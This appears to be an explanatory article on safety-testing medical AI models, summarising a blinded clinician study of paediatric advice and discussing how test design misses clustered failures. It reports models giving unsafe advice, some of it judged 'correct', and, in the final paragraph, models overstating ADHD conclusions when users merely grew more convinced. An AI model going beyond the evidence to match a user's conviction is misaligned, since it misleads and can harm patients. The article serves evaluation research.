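*Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The researchers screened ten model families, then ran further tests on the best four, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two clinicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disputes.

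| Part of the test | Correct course of action | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 477 of 480 (99.4%) | 8 of 480 (1.7%) |
| Complex scenarios | 339 of 360 (94.2%) | 13 of 360 (3.6%) |

Three answers to the standard questions recommended the wrong course of action, but eight were unsafe, so at least five of the unsafe answers counted as correct. A panel asked only whether the advice was right would have missed them.

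All eight failures came from two clusters of related prompts, and the 13 failures on complex scenarios came from two scenarios. The panel caught these failures because the test included those clusters and the clinicians answered a separate question about safety. If the clinicians had read only a random tenth of the 480 standard answers, they would have had a 43% chance of seeing none of the eight failures.

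A panel can also miss a cluster because nobody wrote a question from it. Suppose 2% of the kinds of question parents ask lead to dangerous advice. A 480-question test with 12 versions of each of 40 kinds has a 45% chance of including no dangerous kind. A test with one version of each of 480 kinds would almost certainly include several, but could miss failures that appear only with particular wording. Test designers could start with many kinds of question, then write more versions of any that produce a doubtful answer.

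Experts can suggest which changes in wording to try. In the children's test, prompts designed to create risk led to safety failures in 9 of 120 answers, compared with 4 of the other 240 answers to complex scenarios. Yesil recommends firm guardrails for situations such as parents changing a child's medication. A system could escalate these requests to a clinician even when the model's answer looks correct.

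*When conviction outpaces evidence* tested three models in conversations with adults who suspected they had ADHD. Each of the 24 scenarios had two versions. In one, the user gave more clinically useful information as the conversation went on. In the other, the user mainly became more convinced of the diagnosis. The models went beyond what they could safely conclude in 9.6% of responses to the first version and 22.2% to the second. A panel that read only the first version would have seen less than half the failure rate of the second.
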